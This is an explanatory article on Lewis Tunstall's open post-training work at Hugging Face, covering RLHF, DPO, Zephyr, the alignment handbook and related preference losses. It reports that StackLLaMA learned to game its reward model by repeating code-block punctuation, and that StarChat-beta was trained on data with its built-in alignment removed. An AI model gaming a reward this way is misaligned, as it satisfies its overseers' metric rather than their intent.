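# Lewis Tunstall and open recipes for aligning language models

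## Who Lewis Tunstall is and why he publishes training recipes

Lewis Tunstall is a machine learning researcher and former theoretical physicist. He leads the post-training team at Hugging Face, a company that writes open-source software for machine learning and runs the Hub, a website where people share models and datasets. A language model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Post-training is everything done after that to make the model follow instructions, suit its users or reason. Tunstall and his colleagues publish recipes for this work, meaning the code, data, settings and evaluations that let someone else repeat a training run. Their releases, nearly all of them made by teams, include the chat model Zephyr and the alignment handbook, both from 2023, and the reasoning projects Open R1 and SmolLM3 from 2025.

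### From physics to post-training

Tunstall was a physicist who worked in quantum field theory, the mathematics of subatomic interactions. A university course in Fortran had put him off programming for almost ten years. Towards the end of his postdoc, a friend showed him about a hundred lines of machine learning code for picking out signals in particle collisions. In an autumn 2023 interview on the podcast Learning from Machine Learning, he recalled that it beat some twenty years of earlier methods. He taught himself Python at about 28, entered a prediction contest with some physicist friends and left for industry. As a data scientist he worked mostly with tables and time series. He also worked on giotto-tda, a library for topological machine learning. He discussed the library with Neil Leiser in June 2024 in the podcast episode *Fine-Tuning LLMs, Hugging Face & Open Source with Lewis Tunstall*,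 which also covered the pros and cons of open and closed models.

Tunstall got the idea for his book, *Natural Language Processing with Transformers*, while working at a startup that needed a system to answer questions about clinical notes. A pre-trained transformer (the neural network design behind today's language models) did this very well, but he could not explain how it worked. He could not understand the diagram in the original paper, and he found one blog that explained the concepts and one line-by-line implementation, with little in between. He proposed to his colleague Leandro von Werra that they write the missing book. Neither knew much about transformers, but Tunstall believed that having to teach a subject forces you to learn it, an idea he took from physics. They sent a cold email to Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, partly to make sure that the company was not writing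 its own book. Wolf liked the draft chapters and wrote one himself. After six or seven months of working with him, which Tunstall calls the "longest interview process ever", Tunstall and von Werra joined the company.

His early work there was on evaluation. With the research organisation Ought, he helped build RAFT, a benchmark for text classification from only a few labelled examples. Unlike earlier benchmarks of this kind, RAFT hid its test labels, so researchers could not raise their scores by tuning their prompts against them. An entry by Moshe Wasserblat of Intel did so well that it led to a joint project, SetFit. The method takes a small model that turns sentences into vectors, trains it further to move examples of the same class closer together and those of different classes apart, and then fits a simple linear classifier on top. According to Tunstall, SetFit models with a few hundred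 million parameters performed nearly as well as one with 11 billion and could be trained on a laptop.

By 2023 Tunstall had turned to chat models. His profile on the Hub lists H4 among his groups, and the team released its first assistants under that name. The August 2026 notice for his seminar at the particle physics laboratory CERN, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, lists him as a Senior Research Scientist who leads the post-training team in developing "fully open models, datasets, and training recipes".

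### How a base model becomes an assistant

Von Werra devised a question for testing chat models, which asks how to get rid of a llama on the lawn. A base model may well continue with another question or a story about llamas, because text on the web continues in all sorts of ways. After post-training, a model still answers by continuing a document. An explainer from PyTorch shows how a chat service wraps the user's words in markers for each speaker and ends the text with the assistant's marker, so that the model continues from there.

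Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model what belongs in that open space. People, or a stronger model, write example responses to many prompts. For the llama, an example might advise the user to keep a safe distance and ring the neighbours or animal control. Training then raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the example. For a prompt x and an example response y, the quantity to minimise is

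loss = − Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability the model gives to the next token. This is the same objective as in the original training on raw text, with better-chosen text. It can also be very cheap. For Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), researchers began with 175 human-written examples and had an OpenAI model generate 52,000 more for under $500.

Imitation shows the model an acceptable answer but not how bad the alternatives are. Preference data add that information. Suppose the fine-tuned model answers the llama question twice, recommending animal control in one response and a flamethrower in the other. An annotator marks the first as better. Hugging Face's 2022 explainer *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* explains that annotators compare answers instead of grading them because people's values differ, which makes their absolute scores noisy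 and hard to put on one scale.

A reward model turns many such comparisons into a score. It is usually a language model itself, altered so that it reads a prompt with a response and puts out a single number, r. Training minimises

loss = − log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the reward model gives animal control a 2 and the flamethrower a 0, the loss is about 0.13. If it has them the wrong way round, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the scores apart in the right direction. Only the difference between the two numbers matters.

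Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train the assistant. The assistant writes a fresh response to the llama question, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The early systems used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for the adjustment. Left to itself, this loop can end in gibberish that happens to score well. The designers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model and charge for departures from it:

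reward = r(x, y) − β · KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's token probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy, and β sets the weight of the penalty for this movement. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert describes the whole step as maximising reward minus a penalty for drift. PPO also limits how far each single update can go. Tunstall illustrates this with the video game Pong, where a program that optimises too hard in one direction may learn to always move left.

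### Why most open models stopped at imitation

In the autumn of 2023 the Hub held tens of thousands of open models trained with SFT, by Tunstall's loose estimate, but very few trained with RLHF. He told Learning from Machine Learning that this was because preference data was expensive to acquire, RLHF needed far more computing power than ordinary fine-tuning, and PPO was so unstable that small changes to its settings could spoil a run.

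This was a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, but figures from the time fit it. In 2022 Hugging Face said reward models were usually trained on about 50,000 labelled comparisons, more than academic laboratories could probably afford. It knew of only one large public dataset for a general assistant, from the AI company Anthropic. Compute was also tight, even before reinforcement learning. *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, a guide to Hugging Face's library for this kind of training, estimates ten bytes of memory per parameter. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 70 gigabytes before any intermediate results, on a processor that holds 80. RLHF adds a reward model and a frozen reference copy, and the assistant has to generate new text at every step. Llama 2, the prominent exception among open models, came from Meta, which could pay for the data and compute.

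The same interview suggests another cause that Tunstall did not list, which is that few people in the field believed in the method. When von Werra set out to reproduce OpenAI's early RLHF code, Tunstall's reaction was that reinforcement learning "is horrible, it doesn't work". The usual benchmarks did little to counter this doubt. Tunstall pointed out that training on academic tasks produced a model with excellent test scores that was terrible to talk to, while training on chat data tended to do the reverse. A team that relied on academic scores could easily conclude that making a model pleasant to use was not worth the trouble.

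Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) had meanwhile made SFT even cheaper. It freezes the model and trains small added matrices, with perhaps a million parameters instead of seven billion. Hobbyists had taken up SFT, the part of the process they could afford. Sebastian Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* lists RLHF with PPO as developers' focus in 2022 and SFT with LoRA as their focus in 2023.

### Two early attempts: StackLLaMA and StarChat

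Tunstall's colleagues had by then tried the full sequence in public. In April 2023 Edward Beeching, Younes Belkada, Kashif Rasul, Tunstall and von Werra released StackLLaMA, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained to answer questions in the style of Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer websites. Instead of paying annotators, they used the sites' reader votes. Every answer has a score, so any two answers to the same question can form a preference pair. The team fine-tuned LLaMA on part of a collection of more than ten million examples, trained a reward model on 100,000 pairs and then ran PPO. LoRA reduced memory use because the assistant and its frozen reference could share one set of weights. Under Meta's licence, the team could release only the small added matrices, not the complete model.

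During training, the reward sometimes jumped, and when the team looked at the text behind the jumps, they found mostly repetitions of the punctuation that opens a block of code. Answers with code tend to get more votes on Stack Exchange, so the reward model had learned to score code highly, and PPO trained the language model to exploit this. The team's post, *StackLlama*, describes the problem as fairly rare and expects the drift penalty to generally counteract it. It also acknowledges that the model they showed came after "many experiments, failed runs and hyper-parameter sweeps", which supports Tunstall's complaint about PPO's settings.

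Most chat models gave a polite answer about animal protection to von Werra's question about a llama. Tunstall remembered StackLLaMA recommending a flamethrower for the llama and a boomerang for a kangaroo. Visitors to the demo page on Hugging Face also asked about an alpaca, an alligator and a shark in the pool, and one asked how to remove the llama "in a non violent way". Tunstall said the team suspected that the advice came from parts of Stack Exchange where Dungeons & Dragons players advise one another on handling dangerous situations. The model could have picked it up from the answers it was trained to imitate or from the votes, since both came from the same sites.

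Either way, the episode shows a weakness of borrowed preferences. A vote on a gaming forum records what amused or helped a player, and the reward model cannot distinguish that player from someone with a real animal on the grass. The voters are also a narrow group. Beeching, Belkada and colleagues (2023) warn in *Llama-se-rl-peft*, the notes published with the model, that most respondents to a survey of Stack Overflow, the largest source of the data, were White or European men aged 25 to 34.

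StarChat, a coding assistant that Tunstall and eight colleagues released later in 2023, stopped at SFT. According to Hugging Face's *Model Card for StarChat Alpha*, the team started from StarCoder Base, an open 16-billion-parameter model trained largely on program code, and fine-tuned it on two public sets of example conversations and instructions. StarChat could write code that did not compile, gave wrong results or had security holes, and it tended to invent web addresses. The card also warns that the model had not been trained with RLHF and might produce problematic content.

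For its successor, StarChat-β, the team used an "uncensored" version of a public conversation dataset, from which they had removed what they call its "in-built alignment". Hugging Face's *Model Card for StarChat-β* reports that this raised the model's score on a public leaderboard and made it more helpful with code, but also left it likely to write problematic text on request. The card gives no figures for either effect. Its training record shows that the error on held-out text was lowest after the second pass through the data and rose over the next four, while the error on the training text kept falling, which normally means that a model has begun to memorise its examples.

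### The case for publishing

The reasons for publishing all this have changed over the years, and they do not all come from Tunstall. The most practical one dates from November 2023 and Hugging Face's *The Alignment Handbook* (2023), which he wrote with Beeching, Nathan Lambert, Nazneen Rajani, Alexander Rush and Wolf. OpenAI and Meta had shown that training on preferences after SFT makes models more helpful and safer, but few public resources explained how to do it, what data to collect or what to measure. The handbook was meant to fill that gap. Anyone with a few hundred dollars could teach a model to follow instructions, but outsiders could not easily repeat the step that also made it safer. StarChat-β is a fair objection to this openness, because people who can see how a model was made cautious can also leave the caution out, and may even get a better leaderboard score by doing so.

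Tunstall's own argument in the 2023 interview was that people outside a company can make discoveries about its models. Meta's first LLaMA could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, and he said "literally random people on Reddit" worked out how to extend this to 8,000 and then 16,000. He said the insight later informed Llama 2, so on this view open release benefits the company that does it.

Hugging Face also had an older worry about concentration. In *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long guide to building a model from scratch, the team recalls fearing, after OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020, that the knowledge would end up "locked away in just a few industry labs". They responded with a year-long collaboration that trained BLOOM, an open model of similar size. According to the playbook, strong open models now come out almost daily, and many readers should not train one at all. But most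 of those releases consist of finished weights, which people can use and adapt without learning how to make another model, so the training method can still stay locked away.

In his 2026 CERN abstract, Tunstall extends the complaint to the papers that laboratories do publish. He writes that they make training look clean and leave out the loss spikes, the debugging at two in the morning and the software bug that quietly ruins a run for days, and that "most of the decisions that actually mattered never make it into the final paper". Much of the wording comes from the opening of the playbook, so the view is the team's as much as his. It is also a higher standard for recipes than the handbook set in 2023. Working code and the right settings let readers repeat a success but are little help when their own run fails, so the playbook includes the team's account of why they restarted a training run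 after a trillion tokens.

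## Training a chat model without human labels: the Zephyr recipe

By October 2023 Tunstall's team had a way to avoid the two main obstacles he had described that autumn, the price of preference data and the instability of PPO. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) replaced human annotators with GPT-4, and PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference data without a separate reward model. They started from Mistral 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, and aimed only at helpfulness, leaving safety to later work. Nobody labelled data for the project, but it relied on human judgement indirectly, through models that OpenAI had trained on human feedback.

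### The data: UltraChat and UltraFeedback

For SFT the team used UltraChat, a public set of 1.47 million conversations that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written across 30 topics and 20 types of text. When they trained on all of it, the model made capitalization errors and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. Both faults came from the data, where about 5% of the examples had errors like a lower-case letter at the start of a sentence. The team corrected the capitals automatically, filtered out the disclaimers and other unhelpful replies, and kept about 200,000 conversations. They dropped some good conversations too, as another reason for taking a subset was faster training, according to the dataset description that Nathan Lambert, one of Zephyr's authors, quotes in *RLHF progress*, a late 2023 post in his newsletter Interconnects.

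The preference data came from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts. Four models, drawn from a pool that included versions of Claude, Falcon and Llama, had answered each prompt, and GPT-4 had scored the answers for qualities such as honesty, helpfulness and following the instruction. DPO needs pairs, so Tunstall and colleagues took the response with the highest average score as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They picked at random, rather than using the lowest-scored response, to make the pairs more varied and the task harder. The worst of four responses may have a glaring fault that a model can easily learn to avoid, while a random one is sometimes nearly as good as the best. They did not report a comparison run using the lowest-scored response.

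### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, had published the method five months earlier. They kept the RLHF goal of reward minus a β-weighted penalty for drift, and used a known formula for the model that would achieve it exactly:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The ideal model π\* takes the probability that the reference model gives to each response y and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. A small β makes this reweighting more aggressive. Z(x) rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. But the formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

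r(x, y) = β · log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

(The Zephyr paper prints this equation without the first logarithm. The slip does not affect the loss, which has the logarithms in place.)

The reward model's loss needs only the difference between two rewards. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses and cancels. Putting the model in training, π, in place of the ideal one leaves

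loss = − log σ(β · log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

Every term is now a probability that a language model can compute directly, so the model doesn't have to generate any text during training. For each pair, the frozen SFT model and the model in training both compute the probabilities of the two responses, and an ordinary gradient step lowers the loss.

At the start of training, π and π_ref are identical, so both logarithms are zero for every pair and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of one pair's chosen response by 3 nats (units of natural logarithm), which makes it about 20 times as probable, and lowers that of the rejected response by 2, which makes it about a seventh as probable. With Zephyr's β of 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 × (−2) = 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.474. The pair also has less influence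 on the next update, because DPO weights each pair by σ(−margin), which has fallen from 0.50 to 0.38. A pair that the model ranks the wrong way round, with a margin of −0.5, would have a weight of 0.62. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate.

As a result, the training took little compute. Tunstall and colleagues used 16 A100 processors, and a run typically took two to four hours. Their learning rate, the size of each training step, was 0.0000005. Interconnects gives the usual default as 0.0003, 600 times larger, and Lambert thought the tiny steps were a large part of why DPO worked.

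### What each step contributed

The team measured progress with two tests that use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' responses. In MT-Bench, a model answers questions in eight areas and a fixed follow-up to each question, and GPT-4 scores every answer from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval has 805 single questions, and GPT-4 chooses between the model's answer and one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The first four rows of the table below show the results of the team's ablation, with one pass through the data at each stage.

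| Training applied to Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then SFT on UltraFeedback's best responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| Final Zephyr: SFT, then three passes of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |

Further training to imitate the best responses in UltraFeedback made the model worse. DPO used the same responses and improved the MT-Bench score, so the benefit seems to have come from contrasting them with the rejected ones. The AlpacaEval results support this less than Tunstall and colleagues suggest. One pass of DPO added 0.4 points, and each score is uncertain by more than a point, yet they describe a large increase on both tests.

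The model trained with DPO but without SFT did not learn the chat template, the format that shows where each turn begins and ends. When asked about overtaking the second person in a race, it answered correctly but then kept printing the markers that open a speaker's turn, with nothing between them. This is plausibly because the chosen and rejected responses use the same template. DPO trains on the differences between the responses, so it gives the model little signal about anything they share. SFT trains on every token of the response, so the model can learn the format directly.

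The final model also overfitted badly, by the usual measures. The training log in Hugging Face's model card, *zephyr-7b-beta*, shows a training loss of around 0.5 in the first pass, about 0.1 in the second and about 0.01 in the third. On held-out pairs, the loss was lowest, at 0.50, a fifth of the way through the first pass and ended at 0.75, which is worse than the 0.693 of a model that treats every pair as a tie. The finished model still put GPT-4's choice first in 78% of these pairs, but it had become overconfident, so the pairs it got wrong raised the loss a great deal. The best MT-Bench score came after all three passes, although longer DPO lowered the scores when the team had run SFT for more than one pass.

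The log also differs from the worked pair in that both the chosen and the rejected responses became less probable on average. By the end, the average log-probability of the chosen responses in the held-out set had fallen by about 45 nats compared with the SFT model, and that of the rejected responses by about 83. The margin grew because the rejected responses fell faster, which the loss allows because it depends only on the gap between the two. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert says that the lost probability may go to kinds of text that appear in neither response, and that the practical effect is not well understood.

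### How good Zephyr was

Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, higher than the 6.86 of Llama 2 Chat 70B, Meta's RLHF model with ten times as many parameters. On AlpacaEval, Llama 2 Chat 70B scored slightly higher, 92.7% to 90.6%, but the difference is within the margin of error.

Preference training explains only part of this result, because a strong base model had closed most of the gap before DPO began. Mistral's chat version of the same base model scored 6.84 on MT-Bench, almost the same as Llama 2 Chat 70B, and Zephyr had reached 6.64 after SFT alone. Some larger and better-funded models also remained ahead. WizardLM 70B, which used only SFT on a teacher's outputs, scored 7.71, and GPT-4 scored 8.99. On MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, Zephyr got 61% and Llama 2 Chat 70B got 70%.

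Zephyr was weakest at mathematics and coding. Its model card reports that it solved 12.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Even an example that the team picked to show it following mathematical instructions contains a mistake. In the example, a startup spends $8,000 in its first year and halves its spending each year after that. Zephyr correctly gave $2,000 for the third year, but gave the three-year total as $12,000 instead of $14,000.

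### GPT-4 as both teacher and judge

Tunstall already distrusted academic benchmarks as a guide to how well a model converses. He also told Learning from Machine Learning that they are static and that copies of them are all over the internet, so keeping the test questions out of a base model's training text takes a lot of work. He credited LMSYS, a group of researchers from Berkeley and elsewhere, with pioneering the use of GPT-4 to score chatbots. Using GPT-4 to supply the training preferences was a separate idea, and he said of it in the same interview, "we haven't cracked that yet".

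Zephyr's results are harder to trust because GPT-4's scores determined both which response in each training pair counted as better and whether the training had worked. If GPT-4 favours a certain style, a model can learn that style from UltraFeedback and do well on MT-Bench without being more useful. Tunstall and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since GPT-4 was known to favour models distilled from it and long answers that may be wrong. In Interconnects, Lambert calls it a possible "hard-to-measure form of eval contamination". He also thought that the differences between one and three passes of DPO might be noise, and pointed out that UltraFeedback's prompts included some questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, which makes Zephyr's good score on that test weak evidence of truthfulness.

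Lambert has since written that GPT-4 has known biases toward long answers and text like its own, which make the chosen responses in a preference dataset slightly more likely to come from an OpenAI model or one with a similar style. In *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) report that models from their work on preference data did better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more in use, a problem they traced to length bias.

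The improvement may still have been real. In November 2023 the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 2, a 70-billion-parameter model that Lambert and colleagues trained with settings copied from Zephyr, and the first run worked. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose by five points in the first pass of DPO and four in the second. Its answers were shorter than those of comparable open models, which makes length a less likely explanation for the gain. But Tülu 2 also learned from UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 judged its answers, so its results confirm that others could repeat the recipe without resolving the doubt about the measurement.

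Tunstall's team also relied on their own reading of the answers. He described three "vibe tests" that they gave to new models. The first, from OpenAI's InstructGPT work, was to ask why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Most models, he said, would praise the nutritional benefits. The second, from Jack Clark of Anthropic, was to ask how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, and the most common mistake was to calculate a number from the weight of a meal. Both check whether a model notices a false premise. The third was von Werra's llama on the lawn, which Tunstall considered a test of personality.

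When asked how many helicopters a person can eat, the model trained with SFT alone explained that a person cannot digest "an adult-sized helicopter". After DPO, it began with the correct answer, "Zero". The model card also shows Zephyr answering a question about how to get rid of a llama. In the voice of a pirate, it suggests luring the animal away with carrots and hay. The team selected these examples by hand, so they are no substitute for a score, but they show the kind of fault that an average of GPT-4's scores can hide, and anyone can try the same prompts.

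### What happened to DPO after Zephyr

In a textbook, Lambert credits Zephyr with "kickstarting" the use of DPO in popular models, and lists Tülu 2 and 3, Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B among the models that followed. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) describes 2024 as the year DPO dominated open models.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to Zephyr. Rafailov and colleagues developed the loss and the theory, and had tested them on models of up to 6 billion parameters for controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. There was not yet a convincing general chat model trained this way. Lambert, who worked on both Zephyr and Tülu, recalls in *Lecture 6* that it took until about the autumn of 2023 for people to find the right data and settings. Zephyr supplied a public set of both,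 although UltraFeedback itself was another group's work. Zephyr directly influenced Tülu 2, whose team copied its settings. The only evidence that it influenced Llama 3 and Nemotron is that they came later and used DPO, which Meta and Nvidia could have taken from the original paper.

Later recipes kept DPO but changed the training steps around it. Llama 3 brought back a reward model, using it to select responses for SFT before each round of DPO. Tülu 3 added a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The preference pairs used for DPO changed too. In an experiment described by Geng and Lambert, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model solved 76.0% of a set of grade-school math problems. SFT on answers from a weaker 3-billion-parameter Llama model lowered this to 70.3%, and SFT on answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model lowered it to 46.4%. DPO with the 3-billion model's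 answers as chosen and the 1-billion model's as rejected raised it to 81.5%.

This is stronger evidence for the pattern in Zephyr's ablation. The larger model's answer was treated as better simply because the model was larger, and the test has right answers, so GPT-4's taste affected neither the training pairs nor the scores. Geng calls the idea delta learning, meaning that the gap between the two responses matters more than how good the better one is. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3, released in late 2025, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 were both trained on pairs built from the 32-billion-parameter and 0.6-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3. For the pairs that still came from a judge, the Olmo team used the worst response as the rejected one, an option the Zephyr team had not chosen.

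By then DPO was disappearing from the leading recipes. In *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a mid-2026 Interconnects conversation, Timbers, who worked on Olmo 3, dates the change to DeepSeek R1, which appeared in January 2025 and made large-scale reinforcement learning the centre of post-training. Most leading developers that use preferences now include them in the reward for reinforcement learning. Several of the 2026 recipes, including those for DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, train specialist models and then a single student. The student writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them.

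Timbers suspects that fashion explains some of this, since few teams have published careful comparisons. Lambert guesses that DPO mainly fixes small flaws left by SFT on other models' outputs, and that developers with a more refined process have fewer such flaws. He expects that people who use DPO "will be looked down upon", but still thinks it a cheap way to improve a model for a team getting its first recipe to work.

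## Repeating and changing the recipe: the alignment handbook, other losses and safety training

Anyone who wanted to repeat Zephyr could start from the alignment handbook, the code repository that Tunstall's team opened in November 2023. It has a script for each kind of training and a short settings file for each run. The settings file specifies the starting model, datasets, learning rate, β and number of passes over the data, so a user can change the experiment without editing the code. The filtered datasets that the team used are on the Hub. The installation instructions fix the versions of the main software packages, because a changed default in a library can alter a result even when the recipe stays the same.

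The team also published models that people could check their own runs against. Hugging Face's *H4 Alignment Handbook* page lists five. Four are the SFT and DPO stages of Zephyr, each in a full version and a QLoRA version, and the fifth comes from the safety work described below. QLoRA is LoRA with the frozen weights stored in about four bits each. This shrinks the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, small enough for a consumer graphics card.

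The handbook is still online but no longer very active. In May 2025 Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, listed 93 open issues and a last change on 30 April. The team added the SmolLM3 recipe that summer. A year later beam's *huggingface/alignment-handbook*, a profile on a site that tracks AI software, showed a commit about a month old and almost no new interest, and labelled the project "dying". That label is assigned automatically, based largely on recent activity, and a record of how a team trained particular models can stay useful without much activity. But people who use it with current software may have to fix some things themselves.

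### The library underneath

The handbook's scripts are short because TRL, Hugging Face's post-training library, contains most of the training code. Von Werra's first version of TRL could do little more than train a model to write more positive film reviews. Tunstall told Learning from Machine Learning that it then sat dormant for about two years, until ChatGPT appeared and open-source developers wanted to know how to do the same thing.

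When Hugging Face published *TRL v1.0* (2026) on 31 March, the library covered more than 75 post-training methods and had 3 million downloads a month. More than 130,000 public models on the Hub had been trained with it, according to the Hugging Face announcement. Other popular tools, such as Unsloth and Axolotl, run on top of TRL, so renaming one setting could break the work of thousands of people who had never installed TRL directly. Version 1.0 therefore has a stable part, which follows fixed rules about when an update may break existing code, and an experimental part, which does not. The stable part includes SFT, reward modelling, DPO and two reinforcement learning algorithms.

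The developers explain this design by the history of the reward model. It looked essential under PPO, DPO removed it, and it came back in another form when people began training models on problems whose answers a program can check. The developers decided that shared structure would keep going out of date, so they now prefer to copy code between methods, even when the copies are almost identical. They cite their own mistake of building a common interface for LLM judges, which hardly anyone used.

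### Two other ways to learn from preferences

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens. If a dataset has a single verdict for each pair, nothing in the loss marks the point at which the model has learned enough from it. In Zephyr's log, the average gap on held-out pairs had reached about 38 nats by the end of training. A team at DeepMind proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which gives the gap a target:

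loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

Here h is the gap between the two logarithms in DPO's loss, before β scales it. With β at 0.1, the target is 5. In the worked pair from the account of DPO, the chosen response gained 3 nats and the rejected one lost 2, so the gap is already 5 and IPO would not change it, while DPO would keep widening it. IPO would narrow a gap of 38 towards 5. The change from DPO is small enough that Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists IPO as one of the loss options within the DPO trainer.

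Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) changes the data as well as the loss. It takes its name from two psychologists who found that people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. KTO doesn't need two responses to the same prompt, only a label on each response that marks it as good or bad. With r = log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], and leaving out the weights that let a user make one kind of label count for more, the loss is

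1 − σ(β · (r − z)) for a good response

1 − σ(β · (z − r)) for a bad one

where z is an estimate of how far the model has drifted from the reference overall. A good response lowers the loss only in so far as its probability rises relative to this baseline. The practical attraction is that an app with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons already collects data of this kind, whereas someone has to set up a comparison to get a pair.

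In January 2024 Tunstall's team compared the three losses, as described on the handbook page *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*. They used two chat models built on Mistral 7B, Zephyr after its SFT stage and OpenHermes 2.5. They trained Zephyr on UltraFeedback and OpenHermes on pairs derived from the OpenOrca dataset. For each model and loss, they kept the learning rate fixed and tried ten values of β (0.01, and 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1). They compared the resulting 60 runs on MT-Bench.

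In the first results, IPO was usually worse than no preference training at all. The team consulted the inventors of IPO and found that TRL's code was summing the log-probabilities of the tokens in a response instead of averaging them. Because a sum grows with length, a long response could reach the target through much smaller changes to each token than a short one. After the team fixed the code and repeated the runs, IPO did about as well as DPO, and both did better than KTO. A tutorial from the data-labelling software company Argilla, *RLHF and alternatives*, alludes to the bug when it advises using the development version of TRL for IPO "due to a discrepancy".

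This may be the project's best argument for publishing code along with results. A reader who had seen only the first scores would have concluded that IPO was a bad idea, and could not have learned otherwise from the scores alone.

For the Zephyr model, the smallest β gave the best score with all three losses. The original Zephyr used 0.1, so the published setting was good but not the best available, and someone copying it to a new model would benefit from a similar sweep. The ranking of the losses is less useful because the scores came from GPT-4 and both datasets consisted of pairs, so KTO gained no advantage from being able to train on unpaired data.

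Human judges can rank these methods differently. In *KTO* (2024), Ethayarajh and colleagues had people compare replies from two Mistral 7B models, one trained with DPO and one with KTO, with reference replies from a public dataset of conversations. In 214 comparisons per model, people preferred the KTO model's reply to the reference 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%, a gap too small to separate the two methods. GPT-4 agreed with the individual human verdicts only about two-thirds of the time. The inventors of KTO ran this test, and the two experiments differ in too many ways for one to refute the other. But the result means that a ranking based on MT-Bench may miss differences that users would notice.

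### One stage instead of two

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) merges SFT and preference training. It comes from the observation that SFT on good responses also makes similar bad ones more likely, since nothing in the SFT loss discourages them. ORPO keeps that loss and adds a penalty:

loss = SFT loss on the chosen response − λ · log σ(log[odds(chosen) / odds(rejected)])

The odds of a response are p / (1 − p), where p is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The weight of the penalty is λ. If p is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, their ratio is 1.5, and the penalty before weighting is 0.51. If p were the same for both, the penalty would be 0.69.

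ORPO has no frozen reference model. Its SFT term teaches the model the chat template, which DPO alone had failed to do in Zephyr's ablation, so ORPO can start directly from a base model. The drawback is that nothing in the loss keeps the model near a known starting point.

The saving matters most for very large models. In April 2024, Hugging Face, Argilla and the Korean university KAIST used ORPO to train Zephyr-141B-A35B, built on Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. This mixture-of-experts model uses only about a quarter of its 141 billion parameters on any one token, but all of them have to be in memory. At two bytes each they take up 282 gigabytes, and a reference copy would double that. The team trained on about 7,000 preference pairs for 1.3 hours, using 32 H100 processors. The release shows that ORPO works at this size, but the team did not publish a DPO run on the same base model and data to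 compare it with.

Two years later, TRL still has ORPO in its experimental part, while KTO is a candidate for the stable part. Hugging Face promotes a method based on how many people use it and how hard it is to maintain, so KTO's candidacy doesn't mean it is the better method.

### New base models and human-written data

Moving the recipe to another base model also meant changing the data and settings. For Zephyr-7B-Gemma, released in early 2024 and built on Google's Gemma 7B, the team replaced both datasets with more selective ones. SFT used 10,000 examples instead of 200,000, and DPO used about 7,000 pairs instead of more than 60,000. The team also halved β to 0.05 and gave the model different markers for the speakers' turns. It scored 7.81 on MT-Bench, against the original Zephyr's 7.34. Because the base model, data and settings all changed, it is hard to know which accounts for the higher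 score.

All these models still learned largely from the outputs or judgements of other models. As an alternative, the team released No Robots in November 2023, a set of 10,000 prompts and responses written by skilled annotators. They followed the mix of tasks that OpenAI had described for InstructGPT, with creative writing by far the largest category. A model trained on this data does not pick up GPT-3.5's stock disclaimers or its capitalization errors. But the set is a twentieth the size of the filtered UltraChat, and its licence rules out commercial use. It also has only one response to each prompt, so it could replace UltraChat but not UltraFeedback. The late 2023 Interconnects post describes a new human-written instruction dataset from the team, probably No Robots, as still untested.

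### The missing step: safety

Tunstall and colleagues had left safety out of Zephyr because they considered it technically harder to teach by distillation, as suitable synthetic data is difficult to put together. UltraFeedback rewards responses partly for following instructions, and some instructions are harmful.

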